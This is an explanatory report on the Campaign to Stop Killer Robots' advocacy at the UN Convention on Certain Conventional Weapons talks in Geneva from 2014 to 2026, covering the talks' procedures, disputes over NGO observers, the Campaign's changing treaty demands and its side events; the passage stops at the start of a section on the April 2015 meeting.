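# The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the UN Weapons Talks in Geneva: Statements, Side Events and Government Responses, 2014–2026

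## What are the Geneva talks, and how does the Campaign take part?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants international law against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Since 2014 it has pressed that demand on governments in Geneva, at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The talks have produced no treaty on autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 governments agreed to continue them until 2028. Campaign members wrote much of the detailed record of these meetings, and they wrote as advocates of a treaty.

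An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, defines such weapons almost identically. CCW documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while the Campaign long used "fully autonomous weapons". Meaningful human control is the Campaign's standard for how much control people must have over the selection of targets and the use of force. Governments have never agreed on what that control requires.

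### A framework treaty that works by consensus

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The convention is a framework, and the restrictions are in five separate protocols, on subjects such as mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and explosive remnants of war. States can therefore deal with a new weapon by adding a protocol, without amending the convention. The states that have joined are called High Contracting Parties. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, gives their number as 128.

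The most relevant protocol for this subject is Protocol IV, which states adopted in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before they had come into service. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have cited it ever since as proof that the CCW can act early. The French ambassador who chaired the first expert meeting in 2014 mentioned it in his closing remarks, and Mines Action Canada, a Campaign member, gave delegates a leaflet about it. The parallel is imperfect because a blinding laser is a recognisable device, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same 2014 meeting that autonomy was arriving by increments, in limited tasks on a growing range of platforms. This makes it harder to say when a ban would still come before the weapons were in service.

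The CCW decides by consensus, so one objecting High Contracting Party can stop a decision. Magnus Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* that the CCW, unlike many multilateral bodies, cannot fall back on a majority vote when talks stall, even over procedure. Løvold, who writes the newsletter *Spoiler Alert*, thinks states should now seek rules elsewhere. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus has turned from an aspiration into a requirement and gives leverage to anyone willing to withhold agreement.

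The CCW's consensus rule probably makes states that build advanced weapons more willing to take part, because they cannot be outvoted, and many governments value the CCW for those states' presence. In 2024 Brazil, which wants a treaty, acknowledged that having all the major players in the room was an unequivocal advantage but said it was no excuse for indefinite delay, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

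### From informal meetings to a formal group

On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council. Twenty states responded, and several, including Brazil, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, asked for the CCW to take up the matter. France chaired the CCW's annual meeting that year, where any party could have blocked a decision by objecting. On 15 November 2013 the High Contracting Parties agreed without objection to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May.

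Because the May 2014 meeting was informal, the 2013 decision had the chair report on the discussion "under his own responsibility", so governments did not have to endorse the text and could not veto it. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), the Campaign's account of the meeting, describes delegates accepting the chair's draft with minimal edits and no debate. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists almost the same mandate on its page for the April 2015 meeting, which was to last up to five days with Germany in the chair. A third informal meeting followed in 2016.

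From 2017 a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), took over. It adopts its reports by consensus, so each government can block wording it opposes, which it could not do with a chair's summary. Only the annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties, usually held in November, and the Review Conference, held about every five years, can set the group's mandate, which defines what it may discuss or draft and by when. The Review Conference can also set a new direction for the whole treaty. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the Review Conference of December 2021 set the terms for the group's work in 2022. In November 2023 the annual meeting told the group to work on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", for ten days a year, and to report to the next Review Conference. The chair opened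 the group's last session under that mandate on 31 August 2026, and the opening remarks noted that the 2023 meeting had set the group's task and the 2025 meeting had set the session's dates, according to the United Nations transcript (2026).

An NGO that wants a new treaty therefore has to work at two kinds of meeting. The GGE debates law, ethics and technology in sessions of one or two weeks. A meeting in November then decides whether to start negotiations, but it normally lasts three to five days and must also cover the existing treaty's other business.

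### The coalition and its coordinator

The Campaign began with a meeting in October 2012. Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that Human Rights Watch had invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence, and that those present agreed to work for a pre-emptive ban. In November Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which Wareham calls the first in-depth NGO report on the subject. The Campaign launched publicly in April 2013, seven months before the CCW took its decision.

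The coalition's own statements show its growth. It had 44 member organisations in 22 countries in November 2013, according to Wareham (2013), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*. The Campaign gave its membership as 51 in May 2014, 76 in August 2018 and 112 in June 2019. The steepest rise came next, when Noor (2020), in *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, reported 165 organisations in 65 countries, up from 113 in 57 countries a year earlier. The Campaign later reported over 250 members in March 2024 and over 300 in November 2026. These figures count endorsing organisations, most of which never sent anyone to Geneva. In 2014, about a dozen members supplied the whole delegation.

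Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition from the start. She had assisted Jody Williams in the campaign against landmines, for which Williams and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. Wareham later worked for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The Campaign's practice in Geneva drew a good deal on that experience, and Wareham wrote of a "tried and tested methodology".

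Her report on the May 2014 meeting describes what the job involved. On 3 December 2013, less than three weeks after the CCW decision, Campaign representatives met Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who would chair the meeting, and asked what outcome he wanted. Wareham and her colleagues stayed in regular touch with his team for the next six months, and she dealt with the UN disarmament office over the delegation. In late February 2014, some 50 NGO representatives met in London to plan the year. In March, the Campaign sent its members an "Action Alert" with sample talking points to adapt when pressing their governments to take an active part. In April, members in Ireland and Canada held briefings, approached parliamentarians and met foreign ministry officials. A week before the meeting opened, the Campaign issued a set of frequently asked questions about the CCW, and on the eve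 of the meeting its representatives briefed 20 correspondents at the UN in Geneva.

The delegation had 40 people. Wareham spoke for the coalition at the beginning and the end, and eight member organisations made their own statements. Campaigners met diplomats throughout the week and held a side event each day. In September Wareham published the report, which included summaries of what each country had said. The summaries drew on her notes and those of colleagues at Human Rights Watch and at Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), another Campaign member.

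That report is a useful record, but it is also a coalition's account of its own performance. It notes that 14 of the 26 states that spoke on the last day acknowledged civil society, which readers can check against the statements. Its description of a "positive atmosphere" is harder to check. Wareham did include one clear criticism of the event, that all 18 invited expert speakers were men.

Throughout her time as the Campaign's coordinator, Wareham also worked for Human Rights Watch as advocacy director of its Arms Division. In Geneva she usually made clear which organisation she was speaking for. In November 2013 she thanked the chair for letting her speak "in my capacity as coordinator". Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation List* (2015), for April 2015, names her as the Campaign's head of delegation and lists four other Human Rights Watch staff separately under their employer. At the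 first GGE meeting in 2017, she told delegates in *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* that they would hear from member organisations after her. Human Rights Watch makes its own statements and publishes its own reports, and has continued to do so since she stepped down as coordinator. Four days before the 2026 Review Conference, it warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

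Mary Wareham stopped coordinating the Campaign in March 2021 and handed over to its staff. She said the pandemic had hastened her long-planned return from the United States to New Zealand, her home country. She stayed at Human Rights Watch, where she is now deputy director of the Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division and manages its arms programme, according to her biography there, *Mary Wareham*.

Others had begun to speak for the coalition before she left. Ousman Noor delivered its statement in September 2020, at what he said was his first GGE meeting. (The published text is dated 2019 but refers to the pandemic.) Luís Campani spoke for the Campaign in August 2024. By 2026 its most prominent voice was Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) includes her reaction to the Review Conference.

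### What observers may do, and the fight over it

The Campaign attends as an observer, as do UN agencies, the ICRC, the European Union and other international organisations. It had its first CCW nameplate in 2014. Observers may speak in the plenary, circulate papers and hold events alongside the official session. They normally speak late. At the 2014 opening, states spoke first, followed by the UN's disarmament research institute and the ICRC before lunch and the NGOs after it. Observers have no vote and no part in consensus, so the Campaign cannot block a decision by objecting to it.

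For most of the first decade, governments did not interfere with this practice. Acheson (2022) reports in *Road to nowhere* that NGOs sat through the late-night sessions at which the GGE adopted its reports in 2018 and 2019. Ray Acheson works for WILPF, and most accounts of the disputes that followed come from WILPF or the Campaign itself.

The trouble began in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March the Russian delegation said that travel restrictions discriminated against its experts and refused to let the GGE meet formally. *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022) reports that the argument took up two of the five days, and that civil society found it harder to follow the informal talks held afterwards. *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (Acheson, 2022) reports that in July Russia challenged the NGOs directly, with support from India.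 On the last evening the chair had to release the interpreters and move the meeting to another room, and Russia argued that NGOs had no right to go there. Eleven states, including Pakistan and the United States, supported the NGOs, and the chair let them stay.

That November the same objection succeeded. When formal time ran out at 6 p.m. on the last day, delegates had not agreed on the length of the next year's talks, and they moved to another room without interpreters or a webcast. Russia objected again, other states defended the NGOs, and the chair asked the NGOs to leave, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots*. Governments then agreed to ten days of talks for 2023, the number Russia wanted, although others had asked for twenty.

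Since then Russia has mostly raised the issue at the start of meetings, when consensus gives it the most leverage. A CCW meeting has to adopt an agenda and adopt or confirm its rules of procedure before formal business can begin, and any party can withhold agreement. In November 2023 Russia said observers should speak only in informal mode. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) describes how the whole meeting went ahead informally after a day of argument, and how observers had to leave the room on the final day, when states discussed the GGE's new mandate.

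A year later Russia offered to confirm the rules if each NGO spoke only once, informally, after states had finished all their substantive business, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". It argued that the chapter on observers was vague and that observers had abused it. Austria replied that the text clearly intended observers to take an active part and that a state could already raise a point of order against a political speech. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so heavily. The meeting again moved into informal session. The Campaign and Human Rights Watch both still spoke, but the dispute took up most of the first day of the three-day meeting.

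In 2025 governments cut the annual meeting to a single day and skipped the general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. In *Working paper* (2025), a UN document from that month, Australia complained on behalf of 49 other states that attempts to restrict observers had "once again dominated our proceedings". This confirms that the problem NGOs had reported was real. The United States had argued for observers in 2024 but is not listed among those states.

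The dispute escalated in November 2026. In the week before the Review Conference, two annual meetings on existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted all observer statements in one segment at the end of the day, and an assurance that the segment would stop if any state party complained of political content. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Løvold says the real target was the European Union, because it had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The restrictions would also have applied to NGOs.

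On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. The conference turned to autonomous weapons later that week, and governments argued over the final wording in a closed-door meeting that ran into the early hours of Saturday.

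## What did the Campaign's statements demand, and how did the demands change?

In Geneva, the Campaign told governments how long they should talk, in what body, when they should start negotiating a treaty, and what the treaty should contain. Its demands about procedure generally became more urgent as the talks went on. Its demands for the treaty's contents changed mainly between 2018 and 2024, from a simple ban to a mixture of prohibitions and regulations.

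### From longer talks to negotiations

Wareham asked for fairly little when the first informal meeting opened on 13 May 2014. She called the four days "a good place to start" and said the Campaign expected governments to decide in November on a formal Group of Governmental Experts "with a view to negotiations". In her closing statement on 16 May, she proposed "perhaps four weeks instead of four days". The Campaign was already saying it wanted a treaty, but few governments had worked out a position. By its count, more than 40 had spoken about the weapons in the past year, and only the United States and the United Kingdom had publicly explained their policy.

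In November 2015 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked for a group, open to all states and registered NGOs, to prepare for a negotiating mandate at the December 2016 Review Conference. It thought the negotiations should take a year or two. Governments set up the group but gave it no mandate to negotiate. In *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* (2017), the Campaign set a new timetable, asking for a mandate at the end of 2018 and a finished protocol by the end of 2019.

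In August 2018 Wareham urged the GGE to recommend that mandate, and dismissed codes of conduct, "meek political declarations" and more committees as insufficient. The Campaign has held this position since. Human Rights Watch (2023) set out the reasoning that a treaty creates clear obligations to which others can hold its members, and can also stigmatise a weapon among states that never join.

The Campaign's tone hardened in 2019. In March, Wareham told delegates that its faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating". She reported a growing concern that military powers were using the talks to placate civil society and manage the media. She also noted that the states opposing a treaty were investing heavily in weapons with less human control. In June, in its *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Campaign refused to comment on most of the chair's draft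 conclusions because it feared that weak measures would serve to justify further investment. It said that if governments would not negotiate in the CCW, interested states would "move down another path" with the Campaign. On 14 November, the Campaign called for negotiations "here at the CCW or elsewhere".

### What "elsewhere" meant

Many delegates would have known that governments had gone outside the CCW before to ban a weapon. In 1996 CCW states tightened the protocol on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and they adopted one in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a vote if consensus failed. Governments also negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. Wareham had worked on the campaigns for both bans. Governments now treat the two treaties as part of the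 same body of law as the CCW. In September 2026 Norway described them as complementing the CCW, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026).

The landmine treaty shows that willing states can agree on a ban in about a year without the largest military powers. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Such absences would matter more for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the states most likely to stay outside include some of the leading developers. States that join may also leave later, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the landmine treaty in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. The stigma that Human Rights Watch describes may restrain some states outside a treaty, but it is less likely to do so when they regard the weapon as decisive.

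The Campaign kept working through the CCW after 2019. In the statement of 21 September 2020 (misdated 2019 in its heading), Noor asked for measurable progress by the Review Conference of December 2021. The Campaign's *Momentum towards a new legal framework* called that conference the CCW's "final chance" to prove itself an appropriate forum. When the conference failed to agree on negotiations, the Campaign accused a minority that included the United States and Russia of holding the majority hostage. It expressed hope that treaty negotiations would start in 2022, but they did not. In November 2022, Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty because its members lacked a common purpose, relied on consensus, worked without deadlines and put inclusive participation at risk.

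In its statement for the August 2024 GGE session, the Campaign, now calling itself Stop Killer Robots, urged states to adopt a resolution at the UN General Assembly mandating negotiations that same year, as an alternative to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). The General Assembly includes every UN member and can decide by vote, so a small minority could not block the decision. The attempt failed, and at the CCW's annual meeting in November, Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that a few states had made the resolution less ambitious and so confined formal work on an instrument to the CCW "for the time being". The Campaign's renewed attention to the CCW in 2025 and 2026 was therefore due in good part to the lack of another forum.

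It was also partly due to the GGE's progress. Since 2024 the group had been working on a "rolling text", the chair's successive drafts of elements for an instrument. In November 2025 Stop Killer Robots said the common ground was now good enough to launch negotiations, "with all those who are willing to do so". In August 2026, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the Campaign asked the coming Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. The landmine negotiations had taken about that long, and the Campaign's estimate of the time needed had hardly changed since 2015.

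The same briefing proposed a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. The Secretary-General then asks all the High Contracting Parties for their views, and if a majority agrees (65 or more, according to the Campaign), a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. The Campaign counted 66 parties that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, one more than the minimum. But a government that favours negotiations may still hesitate to start them over the objections of Russia and the United States. The Campaign also did not explain how such a conference would adopt its final text.

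After the last GGE session, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the GGE's final text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress made. On the opening day of the Review Conference, Nicole van Rooijen said in a statement to *Newsweek* that only about a dozen states opposed a legally binding instrument (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). The day after the conference closed, another advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, returned to the 2019 demand when the headline of its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue "elsewhere".

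### From a ban to prohibitions and regulations

In May 2014 the Campaign's substantive demand was a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The ban was to be pre-emptive because the weapons did not yet exist. Wareham described existing robotic systems as precursors that showed a trend towards greater autonomy.

She also used the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a British NGO that co-founded the Campaign, had introduced in 2013. The NGO is named after a provision in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. The word "meaningful" rules out an operator who merely presses a button when a machine prompts them to. The phrase also let governments discuss what the person using a machine understood and decided, without having to agree on how much autonomy the machine had. In November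 2015 the Campaign backed Article 36's call, made earlier in the same session, for governments to put the concept at the centre of their talks.

At first, the Campaign used the phrase "meaningful human control" mainly to describe what it wanted to ban. In 2018 it made human control a requirement in its own right. On 9 April Wareham asked governments to negotiate a ban treaty, to specify the control that people must have over selecting and engaging targets, and to adopt national laws. She wanted that control to apply to every individual attack, a strict standard that an officer would probably not meet by approving a mission and leaving a machine to choose several targets during it. By June 2019 the Campaign wanted a treaty to make meaningful human control compulsory and "thereby prohibit fully autonomous weapons", so that the ban would follow from the requirement.

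In its September 2020 statement, the Campaign still called for banning the weapons and retaining human control. By 4 March 2024, Stop Killer Robots (2024) described its members' shared aim as international law "prohibiting and regulating" autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had already set out this structure in its November 2022 report, which called for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, prohibit those that target people, and regulate all others so that people keep control of them. The ICRC had recommended a similar division between prohibition and regulation in May 2021.

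The Campaign did not announce or explain a change of policy in any of these statements, but they suggest some reasons for one. One is that governments had been moving in the same direction. In March 2019 Wareham reported that many of them wanted a treaty to "prohibit or restrict" the weapons, and five years later the Campaign listed the need for both prohibitions and regulations among the understandings governments had come to share.

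The Campaign's definition had also widened by March 2024, when it described systems that use sensors to select and engage targets, so that no operator determines "specifically where, when or against what force is applied". This would include shipboard guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, which navies have used for decades and are unlikely to give up. A ban is enough for weapons that by definition lack human control, but a treaty covering this larger class also needs rules for use. The word "pre-emptive" no longer fitted either. At UN consultations in New York in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) recalled that people had seen autonomous weapons as a future problem when the Campaign began, and said that there were now reports of weapons with worrying levels of autonomy in Gaza and Ukraine.

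The newer position is less absolute, since it accepts that some autonomous weapons will remain lawful. It also covers more weapons and adds a prohibition on systems that target people, which the early statements did not spell out. After the failed Review Conference of 2021, Richard Moyes of Article 36 pressed for a line against "the killing of people by machines", according to Amnesty International's *Geneva*. Because this prohibition depends on what the weapon attacks, a system that fires only at missiles could be lawful under suitable limits, but a gun that fires at human shapes would be unlawful however tightly its operator restricted its use.

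In August 2024 the Campaign objected that the rolling text did not address the ethics of targeting people. It failed to get a prohibition on anti-personnel systems into the final text of September 2026. The ICRC, which also wanted the prohibition, told governments that they should settle the matter during negotiations and not use it as a reason for delay, according to a second transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Campaign had taken the same position in August, when it insisted on the prohibition but did not make it a condition for starting negotiations.

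The Campaign's approach to draft texts changed along with its demands. In 2019 it refused to discuss most of a draft it considered worthless, but by March 2026 it was proposing edits to single phrases. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), Lauren Barnard asked delegates to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" from one section because the Campaign wanted the text to become a binding instrument. Most of the statements Stop Killer Robots lists for September 2026 have paragraph numbers in their titles.

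The table compares the Campaign's opening statement of 2014 with the full text of its statement for 26 August 2024 and its briefing of August 2026. Luís Campani read only an abridged version of the 2024 text at the meeting (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). The 2026 briefing is a written paper for governments and sets out the Campaign's demands that year more fully than its short comments on the draft.

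| | 13 May 2014 | 26 August 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon described | Future "fully autonomous weapons" that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control | Autonomous weapons, with reports of such drones in Ukraine; separately, AI systems that suggest human targets | Autonomous weapons already deployed, for example in Ukraine; separately, other military AI |
| Rule sought | Pre-emptive ban on development, production and use | A treaty with "legal red lines" that also deals with the targeting of people and human rights | A binding instrument on meaningful human control, with a prohibition on anti-personnel systems |
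| Forum | The CCW, through a formal group of experts | An inclusive forum that a small minority cannot block, through the General Assembly | A CCW protocol, by consensus or under Article 8; the forum matters less than starting |
| Urgency | A decision in November to expand the talks | A mandate to negotiate that year; new law by 2026 | A mandate in November; one year of negotiations |

### The reasons the Campaign gave

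Human dignity is one of the Campaign's oldest arguments. Summing up the debate in May 2014, Wareham said that autonomous weapons could take human life without respecting it. In August 2018 she called it "abhorrent, immoral, and an affront to the concept of human dignity" to let machines select targets and use force without meaningful human control. In more recent statements, the Campaign uses the term "digital dehumanisation", meaning the reduction of people to data that a machine processes to harm them. The argument applies even to a weapon that never hits the wrong person, but someone who judges weapons only by the number of civilians they kill has little reason to accept it.

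The argument from the laws of war is more open to evidence. Those laws require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain. In March 2024 the Campaign said that states needed meaningful human control to meet their existing obligations. A government can reply that better sensors and software may one day let weapons comply with the rules as well as soldiers do. The Campaign has also rejected the idea that legal reviews of new weapons are enough. Each state conducts its own, so reviews alone cannot create a common limit.

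The Campaign has also relied on the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and is named after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens. It provides that in cases no treaty covers, people remain under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". The preamble of the CCW repeats it. In May 2014 Wareham interpreted it as requiring governments to take these principles into account, and cited media coverage of the meeting as a sign of public concern. In November 2019 the Campaign cited a new poll in ten European countries, in which three-quarters of those surveyed wanted their governments to work towards an international ban. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful on its own or only guides the interpretation of other rules. A poll is also an uncertain measure of public conscience, since most respondents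 will have thought little about the subject. The clause supports the case for new law more strongly than the claim that existing law already prohibits these weapons.

The accountability gap concerns unlawful attacks in which a machine chose the target. The commander may not have foreseen the choice and the programmer may never have intended it, so a court could struggle to hold either responsible. The Campaign usually asserts this point briefly in its statements. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, and welcomed wording in the rolling text that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. That wording keeps responsibility with people in principle but does not specify which person a court should convict.

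Wareham also raised proliferation in 2014, along with the weapons' cost and the threat to the traditional chain of command. In November 2019 the Campaign told governments that it was "not driven by concerns over 'killer robots running amok'". In September 2020 Noor argued that countries investing in civilian robotics should regulate the weapons early to avoid a public backlash against the technology. By August 2024 the Campaign was describing a competition for military advantage between the United States, Russia and others, which it said carried grave risks for peace.

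### Gaza and systems that advise

In its statement for August 2024, the Campaign addressed a different kind of technology, AI "decision support systems". It said it was horrified by reports that Israel was using them in Gaza to suggest human targets, and that people approved the suggestions with minimal checking. The Israeli military has disputed such reports and says its analysts verify targets themselves. Even if the reports are accurate, these systems are not autonomous weapons as the Campaign defines them, because they only recommend targets and a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon needs no such approval (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

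Some of the Campaign's reasons also apply to systems that recommend targets for a person to approve. A list of people generated from data can be as dehumanising as a sensor reading, and an officer who approves names in seconds may fail to check properly whether each person is a lawful target. The software can also spread easily between armies. The claim that a machine takes a life with no human decision applies only to autonomous weapons. The strict form of the accountability gap is also limited to those weapons, because a person who approves a recommended strike can be asked to answer for it, although that responsibility means less if the approval was a formality. Public opposition to weapons that select their own targets is poor evidence of how the public views systems that advise people.

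In August 2024, the Campaign distinguished autonomous weapons from other military uses of AI. It asked governments to deal with those other uses "alongside" legal rules on autonomous weapons, then cited reports of drones in Ukraine when it turned back to "autonomous weapons systems specifically". The May 2025 statement was less careful, since it named both Gaza and Ukraine as places where weapons with worrying autonomy were in use. The August 2026 briefing restored the distinction. It gave Ukraine as its example of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and discussed American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza as cases of "military AI more broadly". A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover systems that only recommend targets, which would remain under existing law.

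## What happened at the side events and briefings?

A side event gives the Campaign about an hour and a half, compared with the few minutes it usually gets near the end of a long list of speakers in plenary. CCW sessions normally break from 1 to 3 p.m., and since 2014 the Campaign has used that time to bring delegates and journalists to another room in the Palais des Nations, with free sandwiches in the early years. Its speakers can develop an argument and answer questions, and diplomats can ask them without announcing a national position. The events are still advocacy, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015 CCW meeting on killer robots* (2015) gives their purpose as presenting civil society's views and making the case for a ban.

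### Four lunchtimes in May 2014

For the first expert meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) scheduled daily events on the need for new law (Tuesday), technical and operational concerns (Wednesday), ethics (Thursday) and "the way forward" (Friday). All 13 speakers represented member organisations or had joined the Campaign's delegation. On Friday, Jody Williams and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch shared the panel with Jayantha Dhanapala, a former UN disarmament chief and president of the scientists' network Pugwash, according to Pugwash's *Geneva killer robot side event* (2014). Six of the 13 speakers were women. The official agenda had no women speakers, although the Campaign had offered its own female experts, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2014).

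The side events also let the Campaign present views missing from the official panels. On Wednesday afternoon, three legal scholars told the plenary that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch objected the next morning that other legal experts disagreed. She had already spoken about the need for new law at Tuesday's side event, where attendance was optional.

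Wareham reported that each event drew more than 100 delegates, including representatives of dozens of states, and that the question sessions were lively. That would be a good turnout for a meeting attended by 86 governments, but the figure comes from the Campaign itself and has no breakdown. She did not record whether the events changed anyone's mind, and the later accounts of side events do not measure their effect on delegates either.

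Members timed their publications for the same week. On 12 May, the day the Campaign briefed UN correspondents, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic released *Shaking the Foundations*, a 26-page report that extended the debate from war to policing. Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war and is generally stricter than the laws of war about when officials may kill. Human Rights Watch summarised its objections under three rights in *Keep ‘Killer Robots’ Out of Policing* (2014). Nobody could program a weapon for every situation, so it might kill people unlawfully and violate the right to life. Victims' relatives would struggle to get anyone punished or obtain compensation, which would undermine the right to a remedy. The third objection was the Campaign's usual one about human dignity.

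The report took the Campaign beyond armed conflict, the CCW's usual subject. A year later, Human Rights Watch (2015) told the CCW that police might use autonomous weapons for riot and border control, and asked that the Human Rights Council also keep the subject on its agenda.

Williams released an appeal for a ban, signed by 20 Nobel Peace laureates. Delegates also received an updated memo from Article 36 and a Human Rights Watch handout, *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), which set out 12 arguments for a ban.

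### The debate between Arkin and Sharkey

On the first afternoon, the official session included a debate between two roboticists who had been arguing about these weapons since at least 2010. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain". He said robots could be faster and smarter, and with proper development might "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of" and so save civilian lives. His opponent, Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that co-founded the Campaign.

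Sharkey replied that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to distinguish combatants from civilians. He said that no one could calculate how much civilian harm a military advantage justified, and that this took the judgement of an experienced commander. He called Arkin's hopes for the technology a "dream" and doubted that a country would limit the weapons to the circumstances Arkin had in mind. He expected heavy investment and mass proliferation, and said no one knew what would happen when different countries' machines met each other.

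Arkin and Sharkey were closer on immediate policy than the format suggested. Arkin thought a ban premature, but he supported a moratorium until governments had agreed on definitions and established whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. He had told *The Wall Street Journal* that nobody should deploy autonomous weapons unless they could comply with the laws of war, according to Georgia Tech's *It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations* (2014). The two men disagreed mainly about the future. Arkin compared machines with real soldiers, who panic and sometimes commit crimes, so a machine would only have to do better than they do. Better technology could weaken Sharkey's objection about distinguishing targets, but it would do much less to reduce the risk of proliferation he warned about, which exists even if each machine obeys the law when operating alone.

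Williams asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. She accepted that robots might be inevitable, but not that people had to let them make life-and-death decisions. A Chinese delegate, speaking personally, worried about designing "even more lethal ways of killing". The next day Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva made an argument similar to Arkin's, saying that machines would not commit crimes such as rape. Heather Roff of ICRAC replied that rape is often state policy. Her reply also applies to Arkin's argument, since removing a soldier's emotions does not prevent atrocities that a government orders.

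This account of the debate comes mainly from Wareham, Sharkey's colleague in the Campaign, although she gave Arkin's case a fair amount of space. Siegel (2014) wrote in *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*, the day after the debate, that the website Robohub had been unable to find a video of it.

### A daily bulletin for delegates

Reaching Critical Will reported on the plenary and the side events in its *CCW Report*, a bulletin of two to six pages. It produced five editions for the 2014 meeting, which it distributed in print to all delegates and posted online. In *A cautiously optimistic first day*, Fihn (2014) summarised governments' statements and then gave the NGOs' answers. For example, when Canada argued that existing law was sufficient, Human Rights Watch replied that if this were true of all problematic weapons, the CCW would have no reason to exist.

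The bulletin mixes news with opinion, and its details need checking. In *Law and morality*, Acheson (2014) called the attitude of the three legal scholars "extremely shortsighted". Acheson also credited Matthew Waxman of Columbia University with the argument that autonomous weapons would avoid outrages that only emotional human beings commit. Wareham attributed almost the same words to another panelist, Nils Melzer. Both writers belonged to the Campaign and were covering the same session, so one of them probably confused the speakers.

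Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Meeting of Experts 2015* (2015) had six issues, one of which led with an article by Williams. A November 2017 issue of its *CCW Report* (2017) had the phrase "civil society perspectives" on its masthead and included an appeal from AI experts for a prohibition. The organisation still offered the bulletin by email for the 2026 sessions.

### April 2015: three events and a stack of papers

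The Campaign's preparations for the second expert meeting are unusually well documented because its invitations described what each panel planned to argue. Much less survives about what the speakers actually said.

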